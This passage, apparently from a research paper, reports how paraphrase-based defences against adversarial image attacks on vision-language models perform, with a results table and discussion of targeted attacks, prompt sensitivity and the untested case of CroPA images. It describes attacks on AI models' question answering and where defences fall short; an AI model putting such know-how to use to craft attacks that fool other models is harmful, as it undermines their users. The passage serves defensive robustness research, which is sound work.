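| Defence | Accuracy under attack without it, % | With it, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ten paraphrases, majority vote | 44.5 | 45.2 |
| Five looser rewordings, majority vote | 47.2 | 58.4 |
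| Five paraphrases, answers with reasons, judged by a language model | 47.2 | 65.2 |
| Full PDA, with sub-questions | 44.5 | 75.4 |

Ten paraphrases alone recover less than one point. The looser rewordings recover 11 points, but they can change what the words refer to, for example from "jeans" to "lower body wear", as long as the same option stays correct. The larger gains come when the model also has to give reasons or answer different questions about the scene.

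A majority vote can hide some sensitivity to wording. If four of ten paraphrases restore the right answer and the other six still produce the wrong one, the vote is wrong. Some of those four might also have changed the answer without an attack, since VLMs often answer paraphrases inconsistently on clean images. Measuring the effect directly would require counting how often each paraphrase changes the answer for the altered image and for the clean one.

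On this evidence, the success of an untargeted image attack on question answering depends little on the question's exact wording and considerably more on which facts it asks for, as expected for LVLMs whose vision encoder doesn't see the prompt. A targeted attack that must produce an exact sentence is more sensitive to a change of prompt, but optimising over ten prompts removes much of that sensitivity for questions. Nobody has yet tested PDA against images built with CroPA, so it isn't known whether the defence still works when the attacker prepares for a wide range of questions.
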